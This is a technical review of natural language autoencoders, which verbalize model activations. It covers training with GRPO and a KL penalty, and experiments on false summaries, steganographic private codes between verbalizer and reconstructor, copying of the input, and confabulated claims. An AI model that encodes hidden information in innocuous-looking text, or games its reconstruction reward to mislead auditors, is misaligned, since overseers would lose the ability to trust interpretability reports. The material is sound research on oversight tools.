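Zhang and Turner were surprised that the verbalizer's loss was nearly the same in both cases, and they don't know why. Perhaps most of the loss has little to do with the activation. Once a summary has begun "The document follows a formal", the next few words are fairly predictable whether or not the claim is true. Comparing each loss with the loss on randomized labels, as in the search for α, would show how much each verbalizer was using its activations.

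### How false explanations can reconstruct so well

Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true details may be enough. They cite earlier work on three-paragraph explanations, where removing the final paragraph, about the last token, ruined the reconstruction, but removing the other two barely affected it. They also trained an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, close to the control's 0.70.

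This also suggests that the plausibility scores don't count some of the accurate information. Claude's false summaries nearly always contained the correct final words, yet the verbalizer trained on them scored only 0.08%. The judge probably treated a correct quotation inside a false statement as part of one false claim. For a text about gym training that broke off at "manual exer", both finished NLAs correctly gave "exer" as the last token. The control called the passage rehabilitation marketing, which is partly right, and the other NLA called it a book. Both invented the sentence around "exer".

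They also suggest that the false statements carry information. Claude's inventions depend on the text, so a passage about exercise leads to different falsehoods from one about baking. A reconstructor trained on enough of these falsehoods could learn to infer the passage's subject from them.

These percentages may not apply to other NLAs. Denamganaï points out that the study doesn't address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. Zhang and Turner note that they used one small, fairly old model and little data, and that even their control made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of verifiably false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the fall from 21% to 7.6% may not be typical. The comparison between the two NLAs is more convincing than either rate alone, because the same judge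 scored both and only the summaries differed.

The Carthage experiments are reassuring only about biases that don't help reconstruction. A bias that varies with the text is more worrying. Suppose Claude wrote "the model suspects a test" whenever a passage contained a contrived moral dilemma. The verbalizer would learn to write this for activations that encode such dilemmas. The phrase would help the reconstructor by narrowing down the kind of text the activation came from, so joint training would not discourage it. An auditor would then read that the target model suspected a test, when the activation might encode only the dilemma and the suspicion was Claude's guess.

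A partial check would be to train a second NLA on summaries that never mention suspicion and see whether its explanations still do. Disagreement between the two NLAs would be a good reason to distrust the first, but agreement wouldn't prove it right, because the verbalizer would still be a copy of a language model that may already associate contrived dilemmas with suspicion.

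## How are the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained together?

After the warm start, researchers no longer need summaries. They take new activations, have the verbalizer explain them, and train both models on how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from the explanations. They can use any text that the target model can process, since nobody has to label it. For their open-model NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave chats a 50% weight at this stage. For the Claude NLAs, they used about 95% pretraining-like text and took the rest from transcripts of earlier Claude models.

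### One objective, two updates

Both models minimize the same loss:

L(φ, θ) = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*; θ)‖², with *z* sampled from AV(*h*; φ)

Here φ stands for the verbalizer's weights and θ for the reconstructor's. The average runs over the activations in the training set and the explanations the verbalizer might write for each one.

The reconstructor's weights appear only inside the squared error. Changing them changes the rebuilt vector, but not which explanations the verbalizer writes, so the gradient is simply the average gradient of the squared error:

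∇θ L = average of ∇θ ‖*h* − AR(*z*; θ)‖²

The reconstructor trains on the same regression as in the warm start, but with the verbalizer's own explanations in place of Claude's summaries. It takes one gradient step on each batch.

The verbalizer's weights don't appear in the squared error at all. They affect the loss only by making some explanations more likely than others. Suppose the verbalizer could write just two explanations of an activation, one with an error of 0.12 and one with an error of 0.20, and that it writes the first with probability *p*. The expected error is

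0.12*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 − 0.08*p*

so raising *p* by 0.1 lowers the expected error by 0.008.

A real verbalizer could write far too many texts to list, so training has to estimate the gradient from a sample of them. The usual way relies on the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With *p*(*z*) for the probability of an explanation and *e*(*z*) for its error, the gradient for one activation is:

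∇φ L = Σ *e*(*z*) ∇φ *p*(*z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) *e*(*z*) ∇φ log *p*(*z*)

The last expression is the average of *e*(*z*) ∇φ log *p*(*z*) over explanations that the verbalizer generates. Researchers can estimate it from the error of each sampled explanation, which is a single number, and the gradient of the verbalizer's log-probabilities, without knowing how the reconstructor produced the error.

This is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones with high rewards. The reward is the negative reconstruction error:

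*r*(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

### Why the gradient stops at the text

In each training step, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample a batch of activations and a group of explanations for each one, then update both models on this batch in parallel. They don't pass the reconstructor's gradient back into the verbalizer, and they treat the reconstructor as a fixed scorer when computing the verbalizer's reward in that step.

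Text consists of discrete tokens, so the gradient can't pass directly through it as in an ordinary autoencoder, though that would be more efficient. A tiny change in the verbalizer's weights makes "Korean" slightly more or less likely, but the sampled word is still either "Korean" or something else, so the error for any particular sample doesn't change smoothly with the weights.

In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev tried to get around this with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. The reconstructor reads discrete tokens, but the gradient is computed as if each token were a smooth blend of all the possible tokens. This would give the verbalizer a training signal for which words to change, and in which direction. He reports that he hasn't got it to work yet.

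He also considered running the cycle the other way, from text to a vector and back to the same text. Every step in that direction is differentiable, and no model has to generate text during training. But this approach needs texts that look like descriptions of activations, and the only source would be the verbalizer, which would make the training circular.

### Scoring explanations against each other

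Using the gradient formula directly would lower the probability of every explanation in the sample, because all the errors are positive, though it would do so less for good explanations than for bad ones. With enough samples this averages out to the right direction, but with only a few the gradient estimate is very noisy.

For their open-model NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several explanations of the same activation. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage. Suppose the verbalizer writes four explanations of one activation:

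| Explanation | Error | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.01 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.12 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.9 |
| D | 0.12 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.9 |

The average reward is −0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The update makes C and D more likely, B slightly less likely and A much less likely.

Training treats activations that are hard to describe the same as easy ones. If the four errors were 1.20, 1.16, 1.12 and 1.12, the advantages would not change. They would also stay the same if the errors were ten times closer together, at 0.155, 0.151, 0.147 and 0.147, although differences that small might not mean anything. The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that a group of almost equally good explanations can produce a full-sized update.

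It also makes some differences between published recipes unimportant. For example, when the vectors have length 1, rewarding high cosine similarity gives exactly the same advantages as penalizing squared error.

Every token in an explanation gets the same advantage. If C names the right dynasty but invents a date, training makes both more likely. The invented date should gain nothing on average, because it will appear about as often in bad explanations as in good ones. But averaging out these errors takes many samples, since each 150-token explanation yields only one number. Chalnev suggests using the reconstructor's gradient to estimate how much each token contributed. This would give the verbalizer more specific feedback without requiring a gradient through the whole cycle.

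### The KL penalty

Nothing in the reward favours readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current word probabilities and those it had at the start of joint training:

β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ starting verbalizer)

The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting verbalizer. The penalty is largest when the current verbalizer often writes something that the starting one would almost never write. A string of odd symbols would have to improve the reconstruction a great deal to outweigh its penalty, whereas the penalty for choosing a slightly better word is small.

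The researchers find that the penalty keeps explanations fluent, although writing quality still declined steadily during training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the paper, attributes the explanations' readability mostly to the penalty and warns that anyone training without it should expect different results. This is plausible, but the garbled text that the researchers describe came from early runs without a warm start, so it doesn't show what would happen if only the penalty were missing.

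The size of the penalty also depends on the reference model. Chalnev compares his verbalizer with the original language model, which receives only the text written so far, without the activation or the instructions. Suppose the activation encodes Korean history and the verbalizer gives the word "Korean" a probability of 0.9. A warm-started reference that also receives the activation might give it 0.6, while the original model might give it 0.01. Treating all other words as one alternative, the KL divergence at this token is about 0.23 with the first reference and 3.8 with the second. Chalnev's penalty therefore discourages specific information as well as bad English, even when the information comes straight from the activation. A warm-started reference, however, discourages the verbalizer from dropping any bad habits it learned from the summaries.

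The penalty may also preserve padding in the explanations. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes several NLAs for Qwen3-8B trained with different length penalties. The author subtracted λ times the number of tokens from the reward, so with λ at 0.002, an extra 20 tokens reduce the reward by 0.04. After 250 steps, this setting had cut the length by about 40% and the FVE by only 0.015. With λ at 0.001, explanations were 28% shorter and the FVE was 0.007 higher, though that increase is probably noise.

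The author suggests that a large part of a normal explanation may do nothing for the reconstruction, and may be there because it satisfies the KL penalty and nothing pushes the verbalizer to leave it out. Some of the shortening came from terser wording, though, and the author doesn't know how much. Stronger penalties also removed useful content, which brought the FVE below that of the warm-started pair. At λ = 0.03, the verbalizer usually just repeated the last few words of the input or wrote nothing.

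### The logarithm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the reward itself, from the negative error to the negative logarithm of the error:

*r*(*h*, *z*) = −log ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖

The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvements, so reducing the error from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the reward as much as reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01. Squaring the error inside the logarithm would only double the reward, which would not change GRPO's advantages.

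The logarithm was added to compress outlier errors, but rescaling the activations to length 1 has since removed those outliers. GRPO would have dealt with part of the problem anyway, because all the explanations in a group describe the same activation. If that activation is extremely long, all of their errors are large, and dividing by the group's standard deviation brings them back to the usual scale. In the example above, the logarithm changes the advantages only from −1.5, −0.3, +0.9 and +0.9 to about −1.4, −0.4, +0.9 and +0.9.

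Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now suspect removing the logarithm may be better. In informal experiments without it, training converged more slowly and the NLAs scored slightly lower on metrics concerning chain-of-thought (a model's written reasoning). But at the same FVE, the explanations scored substantially higher on writing quality and coherence.

They don't explain this result. The logarithm may make reconstruction matter more relative to the KL penalty as the error falls. The reward for a small fixed reduction in error is inversely proportional to the error, so it is more than three times as large at an error of 0.12 as at 0.40, while β stays the same. Late in training, the verbalizer could therefore lose more fluency for a small gain in reconstruction and still increase its total reward. This would mainly apply to training methods that don't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation,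 so it can't be the whole explanation if the experiments used GRPO.

Bazzani and Mossing left the logarithm out, as did the replication *Exploring generalization in NLA's*.

### Settings and cost

Bazzani and Mossing and Chalnev both explain activations from Qwen3-8B, which makes their settings fairly easy to compare:

| | Bazzani and Mossing | Chalnev |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 24 | 18 |
| GRPO steps | 500 | 4,000 |
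| Batch size | 256 activations | 32 |
| Explanations per activation | 8 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 5e-6 | 1e-5 |
| Reward | negative mean squared error | cosine similarity |
| Reference for the KL penalty | warm-started verbalizer | original model |
| Length of explanations | up to 150 tokens | 128 tokens |

Bazzani and Mossing set the KL coefficient to 0.01. Over 500 steps, their verbalizer writes about a million explanations of 128,000 activations, totaling up to 154 million tokens. They repeat this three times with different random seeds for each version of the NLA they test. If Chalnev's batch size of 32 refers to activations, his run also covered 128,000 of them, but in many more, much smaller steps.

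Much of the training time goes into writing these explanations, because a language model generates text one token at a time. In the length-penalty experiments, runs with shorter explanations finished sooner for this reason. Scoring takes less time because the reconstructor reads a whole explanation at once and has only some of the target model's layers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that joint training on Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. This raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The 576 hours don't include the warm start, and an NLA trained this way explains only one layer.

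They also find that FVE grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. Suppose the Gemma run had taken 1,024 steps and followed this pattern throughout. Each of its ten doublings would have added about 0.033, and gaining another 0.033 would take another day and a half. This helps explain why researchers stop well short of an FVE of 1, even if a text of a few hundred tokens could in principle hold more of the activation.

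### Chalnev's version

Chalnev keeps the original weights of Qwen3-8B frozen and trains two sets of LoRA adapters, small additional matrices that modify what the model computes. One set turns the model into a verbalizer and the other turns it into a reconstructor. This requires much less memory than training two full models. Chalnev adds the activation to the verbalizer's vector at layer 1 instead of replacing a token embedding with it. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation as a weighted average of the middle-layer vectors of all the explanation's tokens, with weights from a small learned layer, instead of relying on the last token alone.

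For the warm start, he trained the verbalizer on about 50,000 examples. Some had questions about behaviour from LatentQA, and others asked for the tokens around an activation. None resemble the summaries that Claude wrote for Anthropic's NLAs.

After training, the pair reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This is hard to judge without a baseline score for always returning the mean activation, so his retrieval test is better evidence that the text was specific to each activation.

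However, the verbalizer missed information that the activations contained. Chalnev ran the target model on multiplication problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. On 50 problems with two-digit answers, the verbalizer never gave the right answer, and only 52% of its descriptions included the correct first digit. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, recovered the first digit every time. Perhaps the digit accounts for so little of the activation that naming it hardly changes the reward.

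The training text also mattered. On a yes/no language-identification test, a judge that read the descriptions of final-token activations was right 50.7% of the time, about as good as guessing. Chalnev suspected this was because he had trained the verbalizer only on English. If every training text is in English, the word "English" doesn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. With a second version trained on several languages, the judge's accuracy rose to 78.5%, compared with 99.5% for a probe. Joint training seems to teach the verbalizer to mention what varies in the training set, so the training texts should probably differ in any property that the explanations are meant to mention.

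### A scorer that changes during training

The reconstructor is fixed within a step but changes between steps, so the same explanation can get a different reward at a later step. GRPO cancels out some of this change. If the reconstructor improves equally on all explanations of an activation, their rewards and the group's average rise by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same. The advantages change only when the reconstructor improves more on some kinds of explanation than on others.

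Joint training can reinforce the verbalizer's early behavior. The reconstructor learns to use a kind of detail only if the verbalizer already mentions it sometimes, and the verbalizer is rewarded for mentioning it only once the reconstructor can use it. Chalnev expects joint training to reinforce descriptions if the verbalizer starts out writing descriptions, and guesses if it starts out guessing the original text. Zhang and Turner's experiment fits this prediction, since the NLA that began with false summaries ended up with good reconstructions and almost no plausible claims.

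A rising reward is also hard to attribute to either model. If the average error falls from 0.20 to 0.12, the explanations may have become more informative, or the reconstructor may have become better at reading the same explanations. To separate these effects, researchers could save explanations from the start and end of a run, train a new reconstructor on an equal number of each, and compare its errors on the two sets.

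*Exploring generalization in NLA's* retrains the reconstructor every 10 GRPO steps, because both freezing it and updating it continuously caused problems. Freezing it keeps the reward function fixed, but the reconstructor became outdated as the verbalizer changed, and the verbalizer learned to exploit it. With continuous updates, the reward "collapses to noise".

The post gives no figures for these comparisons. The second problem can't be universal, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues update the reconstructor at every step and their FVE rises steadily. The replication samples four explanations per activation, half as many as Bazzani and Mossing, so its advantages are probably noisier. A reconstructor that learns too fast from small batches could make this worse. Retraining it at intervals seems a reasonable fix for a small run, but there is little reason to do it where updating at every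 step already works.

An NLA's reward is based on the actual reconstruction error, so a verbalizer that exploits a frozen reconstructor does get the vector rebuilt more accurately. This differs from training a chatbot on a model of human preferences, where exploitation means getting a high score for an answer that people wouldn't like. However, the verbalizer may improve the reconstruction with phrases that happen to work on the reconstructor and tell a human reader nothing. A reconstructor that keeps learning is harder to exploit this way, but it can learn to read whatever conventions the verbalizer adopts. In the standard recipe, the KL penalty is the only term in the training objective that discourages either outcome.

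## Can the pair pass information that a human reader cannot see?

A verbalizer can get a high reward by using wording that only its own reconstructor can interpret, or by copying the input text so that the reconstructor can recompute the activation. The FVE does not reveal either problem.

### Hidden messages in a round trip

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Dingeto traces its history in reconstruction training to CycleGAN, an image model that Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler studied in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of image into another and back, such as an aerial photograph into a map and the map into a photograph. Training rewards it for recovering the original photograph, but a map leaves out most of the photograph's detail. Chu and colleagues found that the model kept this detail by hiding it in the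 map as a faint pattern that people could barely see.

An NLA makes the same kind of round trip, with text in place of the map. Text leaves many free choices of wording, which could carry hidden information as the faint pixels did. Suppose the verbalizer happened to open with "Formal register" slightly more often for legal texts and with "A formal register" for religious ones. The reconstructor could learn this correlation, and the verbalizer would then earn a higher reward for following it consistently. Neither model would need to intend any deception, and a human reader would take the two phrases to mean the same thing.

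Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training would probably degenerate into steganography under enough optimization pressure, but they haven't observed this in their warm-started runs.

### Rewriting the explanations

If information is hidden in the exact wording, rewriting the explanation should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore altered finished explanations, gave them to the same reconstructor and measured the drop in FVE. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French each caused only a small drop. The drop also didn't grow during training, but it should have grown if the pair were gradually developing a code.

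Two other transformations lowered the FVE substantially, and their effect may have grown late in training. One summarized the explanation in two or three sentences, and the other made it more coherent by removing contradictory claims. The researchers don't count this as clear evidence of steganography, because both transformations delete information. That explains the summary result well, but the coherence result is a little more interesting, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false. For instance, an explanation might call the same poem a couplet and a limerick. The reconstructor could use both words, since together they suggest short comic verse, but making the explanation coherent would remove one of them.

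The verbalizer's writing got steadily worse over the same training runs, but this seems more likely to be a loss of writing ability than an early sign of a code. If the awkward phrasing carried information, paraphrases should have lost more and more of it as training went on, and they didn't. The decline is still a problem for anyone who has to read the explanations.

Dingeto ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, using his floor-corrected cosine:

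| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words ("the", "of") | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

We would expect roughly this result from a reconstructor that reads ordinary English. If the pair had hidden information in function words or the choice between synonyms, changing those should have caused most of the loss in reconstruction accuracy.

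The loss from paraphrasing isn't negligible, however. Under the earlier rough conversion, which doubles the shortfall from 1, FVE falls from about 0.68 to 0.50. Some of the lost information may have been visible to a human reader, because explanations often quote the last few words of the text and a paraphrase can change those quotations.

Before testing a released NLA for the same model family, Denamganaï registered a prediction that he would find a private dialect. He had another language model paraphrase the explanations of activations from 60 conversations. He measured how far the reconstruction moved, as a fraction of the distance to the reconstruction from a different conversation's explanation. The median was only 0.021, so his prediction failed. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction by 0.152, which he takes to mean that any convention the pair shares concerns word order. The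 shift could equally come from the reconstructor's ordinary handling of English, in which "the user corrected the model" and "the model corrected the user" are different claims.

Denamganaï's test doesn't fully rule out a hidden code. The procedure left quotations unchanged, so any code in them would have survived, and NLA explanations contain many invented quotations. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, although a language-model judge rated their meaning as unchanged. Reading those rewrites didn't reveal what made them different. Denamganaï also compared the outside model's wording with replacement words that the verbalizer ranked highly, keeping the amount of change equal. The outside wording did 0.073 more damage, which suggests that the reconstructor works at least slightly better with the verbalizer's vocabulary.

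A larger limitation of all the meaning-preserving rewrites is that they preserve false claims as well as true ones. Suppose a pair uses "market" for activations that encode a forest. A paraphrase might change the word to "marketplace", and a French translation might change it to "marché", but the reconstructor would still produce the forest activations. To find such a code, researchers have to know what the activations actually encode.

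### Private codes in synthetic stories

Dingeto created this situation in July 2026 by training small language models on stories he generated from a template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, with random filler sentences in between. He chose each item from a short list, such as 20 names or 12 places, so he could check every claim exactly, without a judge.

He took the activation from a point in the story after the name, place and object but before the activity and the ending. The activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't read them yet and they are chosen at random. He also built a second set of stories, about a marketplace, using two templates and varying where he took the activation.

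He then trained an NLA on these activations. Its explanations are sentences that name all five items. He tested whether the reconstruction depends on a word by swapping it for another from the same list and measuring how much the score fell. He calls a word grounded if the fall exceeds a threshold. A word that is grounded and false is a candidate for a private code.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. She would later juggle and find a bead. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror and said that she would paint and find a shell, yet it scored 0.94. Swapping each word gave these results:

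| Word in the explanation | True? | Fall in score when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| market | no | 0.10 |
| mirror | no | 0.11 |
| paint | no | 0.14 |
| shell | no | 0.00 |

The most important word for the reconstruction was "paint", which was false and described an event that the target model hadn't reached, so it can't have described what the activation encoded about Mia's activity. The verbalizer was using the word to convey something else about the activation, and the reconstructor had learned to decode it.

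Codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three on the first kind of story and two on the second. For the coded items, the share of grounded words exceeded the share of true words by 0.30 to 0.80. For example, if a verbalizer named the right place in 20% of stories but the reconstruction depended on the place in 70%, the gap would be 0.50.

The verbalizers also failed to state some information that the activations contained. In the marketplace stories, a probe could read some items from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Missing information in the activation therefore can't explain all the false words.

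### Changing the reader

A false word can help reconstruction without being a private code. For example, the invented reference to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" would give almost any reader, human or model, the same hint. To distinguish private codes from such hints, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's outputs. The new reconstructor should still understand ordinary language but not a convention that only the original pair shared.

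The share of words in coded positions that were grounded fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 with the original reconstructor to between 0.08 and 0.23 with the independent one. True claims remained grounded, which is the crucial control, because they should have lost their grounding too if the independent reconstructor were simply worse. The score for whole explanations fell by between 0.17 and 0.38.

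Dingeto also trained an independent reconstructor on sentences that kept the names, places and other listed words but changed the phrasing and the order of items. The results were within about 0.05 of the earlier ones, so an unfamiliar sentence pattern is unlikely to explain the collapse. The codes also disappeared when he trained the target model to keep the chosen facts easy to read.

The swap is harder to do on a real language model. Dingeto knew the correct description of every story, but nobody has correct descriptions of real activations to train an independent reconstructor on. Researchers could train it on another model's summaries instead, as in the warm start. A verbalizer's score might then fall because its style had changed since the warm start, so they would need to check that true claims kept their effect, as Dingeto did.

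### Why the codes may not carry over to Claude

Dingeto's result doesn't contradict the one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Dingeto's synthetic runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Claude models | 8-layer models trained on template stories |
| NLA | two copies of the target | a separate pair with 0.5 billion parameters |
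| Explanation | free text, under 500 tokens | a sentence with five items |
| Training after the warm start | reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | rejection sampling |
| Test for hidden information | change the wording, keep the claims | change one claim, keep the rest |

In rejection sampling, the verbalizer writes several explanations and then trains on the ones with the highest reward.

The form of the explanation is probably the most important difference. Dingeto's warm start used descriptions of complete stories, so the verbalizer learned to name an activity and an ending that it could only guess. The activation may also encode things that the sentence has no place for, such as the filler sentences. The first template's lists allow only 20 × 12 × 12 × 8 × 8 = 184,320 combinations. The verbalizer can convey anything else about the activation only by giving one of the five items a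 false value, and it can use the activity and ending for this because they are guesses anyway. A verbalizer that writes free text can mention whatever else it finds in the activation.

Real NLAs may still have some of the same opportunity, since the warm start can teach them to invent dates, names and quotations. The choice of each invented detail could come to carry other information.

Dingeto saw a similar pattern on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. The verbalizer named words that had supposedly occurred in the preceding passage. Only 6% of the words had occurred there, but 48% affected the reconstruction at his lowest threshold, and 29% did at the threshold he used for Mia's story. He measured this only with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, so he can't rule out that some of the absent words were related to the passage and useful to any reader.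 The warm start again used a fixed template.

A more realistic case is the NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that started from false summaries and still reconstructed almost normally. Paraphrasing wouldn't settle whether this NLA had a private code, because the paraphrases would keep the false claims. A more informative experiment would be to give its explanations to the reconstructor that had trained on ordinary summaries. If the score collapsed, the false claims were probably a convention of the first pair. If the score stayed high, then probably either the false claims still revealed the subject or the reconstructor relied mostly on the accurate quotations of the final words.

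### Explanations from another model's NLA

Audrey Anurin tried a version of the swap on released NLAs in *Natural language autoencoders are summarizers, but do they have to be?* (2026). She gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to a different model's reconstructor. According to Denamganaï, the explanations remained usable, but the swap undid the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training.

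The Gemma NLA's FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71, so undoing that share of the gain would leave it between about 0.51 and 0.64. Anurin didn't measure these values, but even at 0.51 the explanations would be more informative than those from the warm start.

A purely private code should have failed completely with the other reconstructor, which had no chance to learn it. At least 40% of the gain from joint training therefore seems to come from text that another model can use. We can't attribute the rest to a code, because the two target models may represent different aspects of the same passage, and a reconstructor built from one wouldn't necessarily preserve the details that matter to the other.

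Successful transfer is also weaker evidence of readability than it looks. NLAs trained with the same recipe may pick up the same habits from similar summaries, so several pairs could share a convention that people cannot understand. Anurin found that the explanations relied heavily on invented quotations of the input. Two reconstructors could both have learned to treat such a quotation as a clue to the genre and subject, while a person might take it literally.

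Transfer also does not show that an explanation describes the target model's internal processing. A summary or a direct copy of the passage would work with both reconstructors, because both target models were given the same passage.

### Copying the input

Copying the original text is an easy strategy because the reconstructor starts with the same weights as the layers that produced the activation. If the verbalizer writes out that text, the reconstructor can process it much as the target model did, and then only has to carry the result to the last token of its prompt.

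A human reader can see a copied passage but not the information that the reconstructor computes from it. Suppose the target model reads a contrived moral dilemma and its activation encodes a suspicion that it is being tested. A verbalizer could quote the dilemma without mentioning the suspicion. The reconstructor might then form the same internal state from the quotation and rebuild the activation accurately. An auditor would see only text from the prompt, which they already had.

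Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote sentences from the input, although such copying doesn't dominate. They argue that full copying is impossible because their explanations are under 500 tokens and they train on activations from longer texts. They also suggest that, with so little space, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting would. But they accept that copying could come to dominate under enough optimization pressure.

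Bazzani and Mossing give a reason to worry about much shorter quotations. They trained two seeds of an NLA for Qwen3-8B whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions, while its reconstructor rebuilt only the last one. The explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline NLA, probably because each activation contains a lot of information about its own token, so the verbalizer can read off the passage one position at a time.

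This NLA's FVE was about 0.8, against 0.64 for the baseline reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text. An explanation that did nothing except quote those 12 tokens could therefore earn most of the NLA's score. The NLA does convey something more, since it accounts for about 44% of the variance that the 12-token reconstructor misses:

(0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.44

This baseline shows how much a quotation could contribute, but not how much the NLA's own reconstructor gets from it. Researchers could measure that by deleting the quotations from the explanations and seeing how far the FVE falls. Counting consecutive shared tokens would also mostly miss close paraphrases of the input, which would help the reconstructor about as much as quotations.

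Dingeto's tests on the released Qwen-2.5-7B NLA seem to suggest the opposite. The reconstructor scored 0.84 when given the explanation, 0.27 when given the original text instead, and 0.24 when given a paraphrase of that text. He concludes that the explanations carry much more than a restatement of the input, and that the reconstructor's specialization in explanation-style text accounts for only part of the difference.

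Copying looks more effective in Bazzani and Mossing's result than in Dingeto's test, because their reconstructor had trained on raw text. Its FVE of 0.64 would be about 0.82 on Dingeto's scale by the rough conversion, close to what his NLA achieved with full explanations. The models and texts differ, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, his reconstructor's unfamiliarity with raw text may explain most of the low score in his test. If explanations gradually included more of the input during joint training, the reconstructor could learn to use it.

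Bazzani and Mossing don't currently consider the copying a major problem, because the 12-position NLA did about as well as the baseline on most of their other evaluations and better at dating historical texts. Those evaluations test whether useful information is present somewhere in the explanation, so an NLA can do well on them even if much of its FVE comes from the quotations.

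## Does a good reconstruction show that an explanation's claims are true?

A good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation's claims are true, because training scores the explanation as a whole. The verbalizer's text affects its reconstruction reward only through the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. If the verbalizer adds "the author is a retired judge" and the rebuilt vector doesn't change, the reward doesn't change either, whether or not the claim is true. The KL penalty doesn't test the claim either, since it depends only on how likely the starting verbalizer was to write the sentence. Researchers call a false claim stated as if it came from the activation a confabulation.

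A confabulation lowers the reward only if it moves the rebuilt vector away from the original, and even then the effect may be too small to matter. In the earlier example of four competing explanations, the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.033, so a false claim that added 0.001 to the error would lower its explanation's advantage by about 0.03. The advantages in that group ranged from −1.5 to +0.9. Such a small signal might still affect training over very many samples, but we can't assume it does.

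### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims that their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made about ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims that the text could confirm or refute, then judged how specific each claim was and whether it was true. Haiku made some mistakes, but the researchers consider it generally reliable.

Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. For the Korean passage, "the content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a thematic claim. Naming a particular king is more specific, and giving an alleged quotation is more specific still. Even the false claims were usually related to the text.

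The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims at the final token appeared at earlier positions. Repeated claims were more likely to be true, and in practice the researchers trust a specific claim more when it recurs. The same effect may explain part of this, since a text's theme lasts longer than its details. Neighbouring activations are also similar, and the same verbalizer reads all of them, so ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations would be. For example, a verbalizer that associates contrived dilemmas with suspicion could mention suspicion at every token of a dilemma.

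Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help sort true claims from false ones by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the increase in squared error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. The researchers conclude that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier", so an auditor can't use it to decide whether a particular claim is true.

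The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although we might expect training to replace false claims with true ones if true claims help reconstruction more. The researchers take the flat share as a sign that joint training doesn't directly encourage confabulation, although it doesn't reduce it either.

Newer results from smaller models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language-model judge compared each claim with the source text and labelled it supported, contradicted or unsupported. The share of claims without support and the number of writing defects both rose as the reconstructions improved. An index that averages these two measures correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and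 0.90 for Apertus. High correlations are expected here, because any two quantities that rise during the same training run will correlate. The rise itself matters more, and it is consistent with the fall in plausible claims in Zhang and Turner's control NLA.

Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. In a separate test, another judge read only the explanation and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates:

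| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

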